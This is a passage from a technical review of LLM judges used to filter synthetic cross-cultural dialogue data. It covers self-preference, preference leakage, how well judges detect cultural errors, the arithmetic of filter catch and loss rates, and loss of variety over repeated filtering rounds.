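When a model grades only its own text, as in LLM-jp-4, a general preference for its own writing would raise all the scores. The filter would then reject fewer good examples but also fewer bad ones, as with a lenient judge. A bias against its own text would have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-120b, so the direction of any bias in the Japanese projects is unknown.

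Self-preference does more harm when a dataset mixes several generators and one of them is also the judge. Suppose two models each write 100 equally good dialogues, and one of them, acting as judge, passes 80 of its own and 60 of the other's. The judge's share of the data rises from 50% to 57%, with no gain in quality. A developer who compared the two retention rates would also wrongly conclude that the judge was the better generator.

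CLCA is less exposed to this, because its judge didn't write the dialogues. GPT-4 might rate a conversation more highly if it closely follows a scenario GPT-4 helped write, but this effect is probably small, since the quality prompt doesn't include the setting.

### Preference leakage

A judge's taste can also distort the evaluation of a model trained on the filtered data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the bias towards models trained on text from the judge or a relative. They distinguish three kinds of relationship between generator and judge:

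- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it from the other model or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, and had the same three models judge the students against one another.

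The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across both teachers. If a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. The published figures average this score over the two students and two benchmarks.

| The two teachers, who also judge | Student: Mistral 7B | Student: Qwen2.5 14B |
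|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the teacher. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the teacher itself judged, 8.9% when a close relative did (GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% with older relatives. The score was only 5.2% when students learned from the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating the teachers' answers. CLCA trains by imitation, the method with the most leakage.

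The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance. But a small classifier could tell with 82% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

These results count most strongly against evaluating the trained model with the same judge that filtered its training data, or with a closely related model. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* does this, but CLCA's main test does not.

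The same bias may affect filters in which the judge taught the generator. Li and colleagues tested a longer chain, in which a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for a new student. The judges still favoured these students, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test. Patel and colleagues' early setup was similar, so their switch to a separate judge for the final dataset was sensible.

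For CLCA, the most relevant pair is GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which are closely related to its judge and generator. Their score near zero is only partly reassuring. It means that the two judges agreed about each other's students, but they would also agree if both overrated Llama's style, and models from different companies do share many errors. Yang and colleagues' result makes a shared bias toward Llama's style less likely, because Llama 3.3 70B graded its own answers harshly. The greater risk to CLCA's quality verdict is that GPT-4 misses the subtler faults, whatever the dialogue's source.

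## Can a judge tell whether a dialogue fits a culture?

A language-model judge can catch many mistakes about a culture, but it misses most omissions of things local readers expect. Its accuracy varies greatly between communities. No published test seems to compare GPT-4's cultural judgments in CLCA with those of people from the five cultures, so most of the evidence comes from newer judges and other kinds of text.

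### CLCA's human check

For each culture, Liu and colleagues drew five dialogues at random from those that had passed the filter and asked people to assess them against the norms of their own culture. They recruited these raters by nationality and language through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The Chinese and Japanese dialogues got 5 out of 5, and the German, British and Mexican ones got 4 out of 5.

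It's unclear whether these numbers are ratings or counts of acceptable conversations. If they are counts, the raters accepted 22 of 25 conversations, or 88%. With so few conversations, the true share could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. Even 70% might improve on the unfiltered data, but the raters read no discarded dialogues for comparison.

The check's more precise figures cover the intention labels. Two raters per culture decided whether each label was plausible, both for intentions in general and for those that attributed a speaker's behaviour to the culture.

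| Culture | Intentions acceptable | Culture-specific intentions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 97% | 92% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 89% |
| China | 84% | 75% |
| Mexico | 83% | 71% |
| Germany | 74% | 61% |

Liu and colleagues report averages of 86.8% and 78.7%, slightly higher than the 84.8% and 77.6% that the five rows give.

These percentages are weak evidence about the filter, because GPT-4 never judged the labels. They do suggest that models' explanations of behaviour are less believable when they attribute it to culture. One such label describes a speaker as staying humble and respectful towards a man named Wang Lei, as Chinese culture expects when addressing someone older or of higher status. The German raters rejected about two in five explanations of this kind. A judge model that makes similar errors about German culture could also misjudge whether a German dialogue fits.

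The raters sometimes gave opposite labels to the same text, one calling it an excellent example and the other calling it impossible for the culture. Liu and colleagues combined the labels by majority vote but don't explain how they handled ties, which occur when two raters disagree. One rater cautioned that their assessment reflected only their own region.

The dialogues were in English, which limits what anyone could check. Japanese speakers express much of their politeness through verb forms that English lacks, so an English dialogue can pass without showing whether the speakers would have addressed each other properly.

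### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of which cultural errors judges notice. Three models wrote 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and advice. The requests were set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and the responses were in English or the main local language. Forty-four native speakers marked any passage that struck them as culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 also marked errors. The benchmark includes only errors confirmed by every person who checked them, which left 7,470, or about seven per response.

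The researchers call an error thin if someone could identify it by looking up a fact or pointing to a broken grammar rule. Thick errors depend on how details fit together and what they mean to local readers. For example, a character in a story set in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so no fact is wrong, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

The table shows the share of each type of error that the six best judges found. The researchers used two more thick categories, one for unnatural tone and one for real cultural elements that clash when combined.

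| Type of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Language mistake (thin) | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| Factual inaccuracy (thin) | Giving an Indonesian university a degree course it doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong scope (thick) | Treating "religious activities" in Indonesia as the same thing as Islamic study | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation (thick) | Presenting the scent of jasmine as peaceful, when many Indonesians connect it with spirits and death | 25–55% |
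| Missing context (thick) | Listing Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism | 19–31% |

The best judge overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, located 55% of the errors with a precision of 46%, for an F1 of 0.51. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had helped find the errors, which may have given newer models from the same companies an advantage. No judge located more than 48% of the errors that people had found. All these judges are much newer than the GPT-4 model that filtered CLCA's dialogues, so there is little reason to expect that model to have done better.

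Still, the precision figure probably understates how accurate the judges are. While the researchers were building the benchmark, people accepted 84% to 91% of the errors that Gemini 3 Pro had marked, depending on the country and language, but only 64% to 87% of those that another person had marked. On the finished benchmark, however, fewer than half of the passages marked by the closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro matched a listed error. A likely reason is that the list is incomplete, so the benchmark counts real but unlisted errors as false alarms.

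People may also have accepted the models' suggestions too readily, especially those with a fluent explanation. Even so, this is good evidence that strong judges are usually right about the errors they point out; their main weakness is that they miss errors.

A filter doesn't need to find every error in a dialogue, because it gives one verdict on the whole text. But with an average of seven errors per response, a filter that discarded every text containing an error would keep almost nothing, so it has to decide which errors matter. People rated only about a quarter of the errors they found as highly critical. CLCA left GPT-4 to decide which errors were serious enough to discard a dialogue.

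Without guidance, judges apply very different standards. In another *JuICE* test, judges only had to detect whether a given sentence contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 53% of the faulty sentences, and 61% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Claude Opus 4.7 caught only 24% of the faulty sentences, but 77% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. A filter using Claude's verdicts would remove few good sentences but leave most of the errors in.

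### Telling the judge what to look for

*JuICE* also tested whether a better prompt would help. The prompt gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, definitions of the error types and sample paragraphs with the errors marked. The model found more errors (recall rose from 34% to 39%) but raised more false alarms (precision fell from 60% to 52%). F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441, less than it varied between differently worded prompts.

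The gain in recall was 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. Giving the model examples of only thin errors lowered recall in four of the five thick categories, perhaps because it then looked mainly for factual mistakes and bad grammar. So a developer whose cultural prompt includes only examples of clear factual errors could make the filter worse at finding subtler ones.

Two Gemini models reacted more strongly to the guidance. They found 10 to 12 percentage points more of the thick cultural errors, but their precision dropped by about 4 points, which lowered their F1 slightly. In a filter, such a prompt would probably raise both the catch rate and the loss rate. That may be acceptable when dialogues are easy to generate, but it would have been a problem for CLCA, which had only 69 Japanese dialogues left.

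### Judges agree with people who agree with each other

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, to assess short examples of AI behaviour. In one example, a user believes in *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness, and asks an AI to help keep a log of a visit and the symptoms that followed. The AI rejects the belief but helps with the log. The raters decided whether the AI's response reinforced the user's belief fully, partly or not at all.

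The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the majority label. Weighted kappa measures agreement and penalizes near misses less than complete contradictions. Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well and matched the majority on 68% of the examples. This is fairly good for such subjective questions.

Agreement between people from the same country was much lower, with a weighted kappa of 0.28 overall, ranging from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. The judges were compared with a majority of five, which is a steadier target than one person's opinion, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they did better than people. But the judges agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Where a judge does poorly, the cause may therefore be a real difference of opinion among people, which a better judge couldn't remove.

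*CuBEs* has two limits as evidence about dialogue filters. First, its raters assessed how an AI had behaved, not whether a conversation was believable in their country. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the examples and a reason for each possible answer, which may have steered people and judges towards the same choices.

Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' answers varied less between cultures than people's did, and tended towards one common view. This could be a serious problem for a filter that uses one prompt for five cultures. A judge may give the answer that is typical across all countries and still score well on average, because that answer is often right.

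### Where the scores go wrong

Disagreement among people doesn't explain every failure. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) worked with 19 people from five African communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Luo and Kikuyu in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Models wrote 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Participants scored the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit, and five judges scored them on the same written scale.

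In the table, agreement among people is an intraclass correlation, where 1 means everyone gave identical scores. The last column gives the range of correlations between each judge's scores and the people's average scores.

| Community | Agreement among people | Correlation of judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
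| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |

The Luo result is the best evidence in favour of cultural judges. All five judges tracked the community's scores closely, without any examples of how Luo readers had scored other stories. But they tracked the AmaXhosa scores poorly, even though the AmaXhosa participants agreed with one another about as well as the Luo participants did. None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, though with only about 40 stories per community, a weak relationship can't be ruled out. A developer who saw the good Luo results and assumed that the same judge would work for AmaXhosa would have been misled.

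The judges' scores could also be too high or too low overall. The Xichangana participants gave their stories an average of 24.5, and the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. A filter that kept every story with a judge's score above 50 would have kept many that the community found poor. For Kikuyu stories, two judges scored 14 to 16 points too low, so the same cut-off could have discarded stories that the community accepted.

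A developer can correct this kind of error by setting a separate cut-off for each community, if the judge ranks the stories well. No cut-off would help much with the AmaXhosa stories, because the judges' ranking was unreliable. The pictures may have caused some of the errors, since participants found more cultural faults in them than in the text. The Xichangana stories were also the only ones in Portuguese.

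Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found that a language-model judge agreed with a linguist much more closely on language quality than on cultural accuracy. Seven models answered open questions, in English and Igbo, about Igbo proverbs, funerals, food and other customs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native-speaker linguist each scored 1,238 of the answers on four scales from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, which Gemini scored too high.

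That low figure may be partly a statistical effect, because the linguist gave nearly all the answers zero for accuracy, and kappa can be low when almost every label is the same. The study also had only one human rater, so it can't show how far another Igbo speaker would have agreed with the linguist. But Gemini gave higher scores on average than the linguist on every scale, which is a problem for a filter regardless of kappa.

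A different cut-off could fix the error in Gemini's scores for how well an answer suited the situation. Gemini ranked the answers very similarly to the linguist (rank correlation 0.88), but it gave exactly the same score only 22% of the time. On average, it scored the answers 0.79 points too high on the two-point scale.

*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) also found that two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave higher scores than human raters. Seven models adapted American maths problems for Indian readers, and the judges and raters scored the results for cultural relevance. The judges' averages were between 2.7 and 3.6 out of 5, while those of five raters from different parts of India were between 0.75 and 2.68.

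The Mistral judge could hardly distinguish the best adaptations from the worst. It gave an average of 3.25 to the model people rated highest and 3.21 to the one they rated lowest, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't have helped. These judges were weak even for 2025, so the result is a reason to be wary of using small models to save money, but weaker evidence about the best current ones.

### Are written norms easier to check?

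One explanation for these results is that judges are good at checking norms that people have written down but bad at checking norms that people learn only by living somewhere. Language models learn from text, and people rarely write about what everyone around them takes for granted.

The *JuICE* results partly support this. Judges found factual inaccuracies more often than missing context, as the explanation predicts. But averaged across 14 judges, recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language. Judges also missed many thin errors. The boundary between the types is uncertain, because a model sorted the errors into categories and agreed moderately with people (kappa 0.56, compared with 0.59 between people).

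The researchers tested written norms more directly on 210 responses to requests for advice, each based on a documented custom. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each response was consistent with its custom. The 98 responses that passed still averaged 6.1 errors, compared with 8.6 for the 112 that failed, so passing the check was weak evidence that a response had fewer errors.

In one case, the documented custom was that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. A response said that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. It passed because it was loosely consistent with the custom, but Korean readers didn't recognise any such dessert.

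Checking individual facts had the same limitation. The researchers had a model extract cultural claims from each sentence and search the web for support. The search supported a claim in 2,122 sentences that people had marked as containing an error. For example, one response correctly described *han* as a Korean idea of collective grief and sorrow, but used it to explain mourning at funerals, when Koreans use the word for something much broader.

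The Igbo study shows that written norms can be hard for a judge too. The judge was unreliable even though the questions had definite answers, probably because it lacked the relevant knowledge. One question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same questions, it chose the right option 97% of the time on a multiple-choice test but gave a fully correct explanation only 26% of the time. A dialogue filter has no list of options, so it has to detect errors in fluent text, which takes more knowledge than recognising the right answer among four options.

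The most important factor seems to be whether the judge has the relevant norm available when it decides, as the etiquette test by Ki and colleagues suggested. CLCA's judge had to recall the norm, recognise that it applied and detect that a speaker had broken it. Supplying norms would help with the first step, but a list of customs can't cover every detail that might seem odd to a local reader.

### Rewarding a caricature

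A judge that looks for signs of a culture may rate a stereotype above a believable conversation. For example, it might compare two dialogues set in a Japanese office. In one, a junior employee apologises in every turn, praises the company's harmony and mentions the cherry blossom. In the other, two colleagues complain about the printer. The first contains far more signs of Japan, so a judge that must decide whether each dialogue is "aligned to the culture" might well rate it higher, even though many Japanese readers would probably find the second more natural.

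None of these studies tests directly whether judges prefer caricatures, but two findings give reason to worry that they do. Some of the adaptations that Sahoo and colleagues examined changed little except names, foods and festivals. In one, Billy, who sells DVDs on Tuesday, became Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali, although nothing connects the festival with CDs. People generally gave such adaptations low scores, while the judges gave them higher ones. In *JuICE*, the category for wrong scope includes stereotypes, and even the best judges found fewer than half of the errors in that category.

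Participants in Ochieng and colleagues' study complained that a model had inserted correct names and terms into otherwise generic stories. One Kikuyu name seemed "thrown in" because the details around it belonged to other cultures. In another story, *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, appeared as a food. A judge that only recognised the word as Xhosa could have counted it as evidence that the story fit the culture.

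If GPT-4 rewarded such signs, CLCA's filter would have amplified any stereotypes that came from the generator's short cultural profiles.

A dialogue can also have too little culture in it. An AmaXhosa participant described one tale as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Much ordinary conversation is like this, including CLCA's scene about finding a restroom in a shopping mall. If a filter rejects such dialogues, the remaining data will exaggerate the differences between cultures, but if it keeps them all, the data may teach a model little about any culture. It is unclear from CLCA's prompt whether "aligned" means distinctive of the culture or merely believable within it.

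Even human readers can push a text towards a stereotype. *JuICE* lists it as an error when a football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda, because beer is the usual drink there. But some Koreans don't drink alcohol, and a filter that removed every such detail would leave data in which Koreans are more alike than they are in real life.

People in different countries may also disagree on what counts as a stereotype. In *CuBEs*, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria judged examples that invoked a stereotype more strictly than raters elsewhere did. Each country's raters saw their own versions of the examples, which may explain some of the difference.

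### Whose judgement counts?

CLCA and *CuBEs* both treat each country as one culture. Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that this hides differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. The five Nigerian raters in *CuBEs* agreed with one another more than the raters from any other country did. But Nigeria is home to both the Hausa and the Igbo, whom other researchers studied as separate cultures, and Uzor and colleagues distinguish further between the Igbo of two states. The five raters may have had similar backgrounds, or questions about AI behaviour may not divide Nigerians along ethnic lines. In either case, their agreement doesn't show that they are qualified to judge a dialogue about an Igbo funeral.

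In the Indian study, when one small model replaced American foods with Indian ones, most of the replacements came from four states and none came from the north-east. Agreement between the raters was moderate at best (kappa from 0.21 to 0.59, depending on the model that wrote the text). For one model's adaptations, one rater's average score was 1.26 and another's was 2.48. Giving a judge only the word "India" doesn't specify which rater's scores it should match.

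The choice of annotators also affects what counts as an error. In *JuICE*, 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men, 9 of the 10 Koreans were women, and most people in both groups were under 25. Requiring everyone to agree made the list of errors more trustworthy but removed the disputed cases. Among the Americans, it removed about a third of the errors that one person had marked. The benchmark therefore measures how well judges find errors that these annotators agreed on, not how judges handle material that divides a community.

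CLCA's check had too few raters to tell a disputed dialogue from a bad one. If 80% of Germans would reject one dialogue and 50% would reject another, two randomly chosen raters would disagree about the first 32% of the time and about the second 50% of the time. A split between two raters is therefore weak evidence of which kind of dialogue they read. With ten raters, at least eight would reject the first dialogue 68% of the time, but the second only about 5%.

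## What do a judge's errors do to the data that is kept?

A judge can err by keeping bad dialogues or by discarding good ones. Random errors mostly waste dialogues, but errors that follow a pattern change what the model learns, and the change can grow when a developer repeats the cycle of generating, filtering and training.

### From error rates to purity

Let *G* be the share of generated dialogues that are good, *C* the catch rate and *L* the loss rate. The filter keeps a share *G*(1 − *L*) of all dialogues that are good and a share (1 − *G*)(1 − *C*) that are bad, so

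purity = *G*(1 − *L*) ÷ [*G*(1 − *L*) + (1 − *G*)(1 − *C*)]

Suppose a generator produces 600 good dialogues and 400 bad ones, and the judge removes 71% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. The filter keeps 480 good dialogues and 116 bad ones. The share of good dialogues rises from 60% to 81%, and the dataset shrinks from 1,000 dialogues to 596.

The 71% is the catch rate that *DKL* reports for question-and-answer pairs, and the other figures are assumptions. The 71% is itself uncertain, because people marked only 24 of the 100 sampled pairs as ill-formed. The true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%, which would put purity in the example between 71% and 89%. The filter was also cleaning test questions, which are much shorter than conversations.

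*DKL* gives no loss rate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. For the larger of two books, people marked 15 of 50 pairs (30%) as ill-formed, and the filter removed 31.5% of the whole set. If the filter caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs, they account for about 21 of those 31.5 percentage points. The other 10 points must be sound pairs, so the filter lost about 15% of the sound ones. The same calculation for the smaller book gives 17%, so the assumed 20% is at least realistic.

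The formula is easier to use as a ratio. A filter multiplies the number of good dialogues per bad one by (1 − *L*) ÷ (1 − *C*). In the example, this factor is 0.80 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.8, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to 4.1. The same filter would raise a batch from 95% good to 98%, but would raise one that was 30% good only to 54%, leaving nearly half of the kept dialogues bad.

If the catch rate equals the loss rate, the factor is 1, and purity stays the same no matter how many dialogues the filter discards. The Prometheus 2 filter for booking dialogues had nearly equal rates.

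### Requiring confidence and adding a second criterion

In the example, the judge labels 284 bad dialogues and 120 good ones as bad. Suppose it is highly confident about 200 of the 284 and 30 of the 120. If the filter discards only those 230 dialogues, the catch rate falls to 50% and the loss rate to 5%.

CLCA discards a dialogue if either the judge or a critique gives a confident "bad" verdict. If the critique also has a catch rate of 50% and a loss rate of 5%, combining the two raises both rates, by an amount that depends on whether the two verdicts make the same errors.

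| Filter discards a dialogue if | Catch rate | Loss rate | Good kept | Bad kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first verdict is bad | 71% | 20% | 480 | 116 | 81% |
| the first verdict is confidently bad | 50% | 5% | 570 | 200 | 74% |
| either verdict is confidently bad, unrelated errors | 75% | 10% | 542 | 100 | 84% |
| either verdict is confidently bad, errors correlated at 0.5 | 63% | 7% | 556 | 150 | 79% |
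| either verdict is confidently bad, identical errors | 50% | 5% | 570 | 200 | 74% |

In the best case for CLCA's design, where the errors are unrelated, the combined rule catches more bad dialogues than the plain first verdict and loses half as many good ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined rule still keeps more dialogues than the plain verdict, but a slightly smaller share of them are good. The correlation may be higher than 0.5 when a model reviews its own labels.

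A second criterion can also fail to improve the data. If a critique discarded 30% of the remaining dialogues regardless of quality, the filter would reject a larger share of both good and bad dialogues, and purity would stay the same. A developer who saw only the falling retention rate might think the filter had become better at removing bad dialogues.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 150 of the 600 good dialogues show German colleagues joking at work. If the judge wrongly discards 120 good dialogues at random, about 30 of them will contain jokes. That leaves jokes in about 120 of the remaining 480 good dialogues, which is still about 25%. The developer has lost a fifth of the good data and can replace it by generating a quarter more dialogues.

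If the judge instead treats joking at work as implausible for German colleagues, all 120 wrongful discards might be dialogues with jokes. Jokes then appear in only 30 of the 480, or 6%. The catch rate, loss rate and purity are the same as before, but a model trained on these dialogues learns that Germans hardly ever joke at work. Generating more dialogues won't help, because the judge will discard the new jokes too.

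The same distinction applies to the 116 bad dialogues that get through. If they have many unrelated faults, no single fault is common enough to affect the model much. But judges often miss poor empathy and irrelevant replies, so these may make up most of the remaining faults, and the model would be trained on them repeatedly.

An example in *DKL* shows how a skewed dataset can affect a model. A set of articles discussed short-term and long-term risks of AI about equally, but the synthetic questions about them mostly covered short-term risks. Models trained on the questions often answered with short-term risks when asked about long-term ones, even when the prompt included a passage with the right answer. The generator caused this imbalance, but a filter that discarded most of the long-term questions would have produced the same one.

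Some traits that a model learns are also invisible to a judge reading the text, as the preference leakage experiments suggested.

There is a theoretical result on how much error training can tolerate. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a classifier that learns to assign one of two labels from examples that another model has labelled. A share *p* of those labels are wrong. In the limit of unlimited data, the trained classifier is perfectly accurate if *p* is below a breakdown point and always wrong if *p* is above it. In the notation used here, the breakdown point is

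*p*\* = 1 ÷ [1 + (1 − *C*) ÷ (1 − *L*)]

This is the same as requiring a purity above 50%, meaning that right labels outnumber wrong ones. With a catch rate of 71% and a loss rate of 20%, the classifier would still learn perfectly if up to 73% of the original labels were wrong. Without a filter, the limit would be 50%.

The proof assumes linear models, data with a regular statistical structure and a filter that judges each example independently. It fits dialogues poorly because a bad dialogue isn't simply the opposite of a good one, so reaching 50% purity doesn't show that dialogue data is good enough.

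Feng and colleagues' own experiment with a more complex task shows how far the threshold can move. They trained a small model to compute a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, from a grid of 25 numbers. The generator got only 20% of these problems right to within 1%. The filter kept every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model became more accurate than the generator at a *p*\* of about 0.65. At that value, the filter still kept about 54% of the wrong answers, so only about a third of the kept answers were right. Outperforming a weak generator is much easier than reaching perfect accuracy, but the result supports the idea that training can tolerate many random errors if there is enough data.

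*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating synthetic errors as label noise ignores how a generator's errors depend on what it is generating. This matters for cultural dialogues, where both the generator and the judge may be much worse on some cultures than on others.

### Why did fewer Japanese dialogues survive?

CLCA appears to have kept 37% of its British dialogues and 17% of its Japanese ones. The Japanese rate could be lower because the generated dialogues were worse, because the judge was harsher on them, or both. The table gives two invented sets of figures, per 100 generated dialogues, that reproduce these rates.

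| Explanation | Culture | Good dialogues generated | Catch rate | Loss rate | Good kept | Bad kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse generation | UK | 54 | 90% | 40% | 32 | 5 | 88% |
| Worse generation | Japan | 14 | 90% | 40% | 8 | 9 | 49% |
| Harsher judge | UK | 50 | 90% | 36% | 32 | 5 | 86% |
| Harsher judge | Japan | 50 | 90% | 76% | 12 | 5 | 71% |

In the first case, the judge treats both cultures alike, but half of the kept Japanese dialogues are bad because the generator produced so few good ones. Fixing this requires a better generator. In the second case, a smaller share of the kept Japanese dialogues is bad, but a better judge is needed because this one rejected three-quarters of the good dialogues, and the ones it kept may be those that best fit its assumptions about Japan.

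The published figures don't show which of these cases is true. The human check is weak evidence against the first. If the Japanese raters' 5 out of 5 means that they accepted all five dialogues, a set that was half bad would produce that result only about 3% of the time. But the raters were assessing cultural norms, so they may have accepted dialogues with other faults, and a judge that caught more bad dialogues would leave a smaller share of them in the kept set. To settle the question, Japanese readers would need to grade some of the discarded dialogues. Liu and colleagues say that possible bias in model-based judging needs more study across cultures.

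Whatever the cause, the filter changed the balance of the dataset. Japanese dialogues fell from about 20% of those generated to 14% of those kept, while British dialogues rose from 18% to 28%.

A developer could correct the balance by keeping a fixed number of dialogues per culture. Yi and colleagues did something similar with synthetic images of handwritten digits, keeping the best 10% of each digit so that the easy digits wouldn't dominate. Their filter still rejected too many of the images that were hard to generate. Likewise, a quota for Japan would provide enough Japanese dialogues but wouldn't make them more representative of Japan.

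### Loss of variety

A filter can reach 100% purity and still leave a poor dataset. CLCA's judge reads each dialogue separately, so it can't filter out repetition. A hundred good versions of the same polite request for directions would all pass.

A judge may also favour ordinary examples. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and select the ones that were most predictable to it. They suggest that this favours examples that are easy to learn, which can help when the training set is small. This preference is riskier for cultural dialogues, because the data may lack the unusual but believable conversations that such a judge would tend to reject.

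Their experiment also shows that a stronger model isn't always a better filter. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but when it used the same method to select among Llama 2's summaries, its selection was about as useful for training as a random one. Llama 2's own selection was more useful. How well a judge filters therefore depends on both its general ability and how its preferences relate to the generator's errors.

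### Repeated rounds of filtering and training

CLCA generates, filters and trains only once. If a developer uses the trained model to write the next set of dialogues, filters those with the same judge and trains again, small biases can accumulate.

Yi and colleagues analysed such a loop for linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. The judge has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts an example if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. In one round, filtering makes the model's estimate less noisy but biases it towards the judge's. This improves the model's estimate if the noise reduction outweighs the added bias.

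Over many rounds, the judge's belief wins. If the number of kept examples grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model's estimate converges on the judge's belief. Leaving out the noise,

distance from the judge's belief after *k* rounds ≤ *ρ*ᵏ × initial distance

where *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1. A stricter judge makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

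For example, suppose people in some culture disagree with colleagues at an average directness of 60 on a scale of 100. The generator starts at 20, the judge rates 80 as ideal, and each round halves the generator's distance from 80. The generator's average goes from 20 to 50, 65, 72.5 and about 76. It is closest to the correct value of 60 after two rounds and then gets worse, though the judge would rate every round as an improvement.

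Yi and colleagues found much the same in simulations, where a biased judge drew the estimate to its own belief over 60 rounds. In the digit experiment, weak judges made progress stop early or even reverse. In 15 rounds of news summarisation, performance rose and then levelled off. That test provides little evidence about biased judges, because the filter selected summaries by their similarity to human-written ones, which served as something close to an answer key. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model to converge on.

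Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeated selection by a judge can remove variety from a generator's output. In their model, a judge with fixed preferences repeatedly picks from several outputs, with better-liked outputs more likely to win, and the generator trains only on the winners. If the generator can fit the selected data perfectly, its output converges on whatever the judge rates highest among the outputs the generator could produce at the start, and everything else disappears, including outputs the judge liked only slightly less.

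Each round multiplies the share of every kind of output by a factor that depends on how highly the judge rates it. A keep-or-discard filter does the same, and the factor is the fraction of that kind it keeps. In the German example, the judge kept 20% of the good joking dialogues and all the other good ones. If each newly trained model joked as often as its training data did, the share of joking dialogues would fall from 25% to 6%, then 1.3%, then 0.3%.

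One theory predicts that the model will end up adopting the judge's belief, and the other that it will produce only what the judge rates highest. The second seems closer to how a dialogue judge would affect variety. Even if GPT-4 believed that a quarter of German conversations should contain jokes, it couldn't enforce that proportion by grading conversations one at a time.

A filter can reduce variety even if nobody designed it to prefer one kind of output. Ferbach and colleagues filtered synthetic images by how confident a classifier was about what they showed, regardless of which of ten types it identified. Over repeated rounds, the numbers of each type became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some types than others. A dialogue filter that requires confident approval could have the same effect if its judge is more confident about British conversations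 than Japanese ones.

### What slows the drift

Adding real data in every round limits the drift. When Ferbach and colleagues used two parts real images to one part filtered synthetic images, the ten types stayed roughly equal. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the real data when the synthetic share is small enough. If the judge picks one of four outputs each time, that share must be less than a quarter of the training data. For cultural dialogues, the real data would be conversations between people from that culture, which are expensive to collect.

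Using several different criteria can also preserve variety, even without real data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) alternated at random between two criteria for selecting outputs. They proved that the model keeps producing what each criterion favours if the two favour clearly different things, the model could already produce both, and training doesn't reinforce outputs that neither favours.

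They tested this on images, with each criterion favouring a different type. Their measure of variety runs from 0, when all images are of one type, to about 2.3, when ten types are equally common. Variety was 0.03 with one criterion, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five. Some of this increase is built in, because each new criterion favoured a new type of image. When one of the two criteria determined 70% of the selections, variety fell to 0.04, barely higher than with one criterion.

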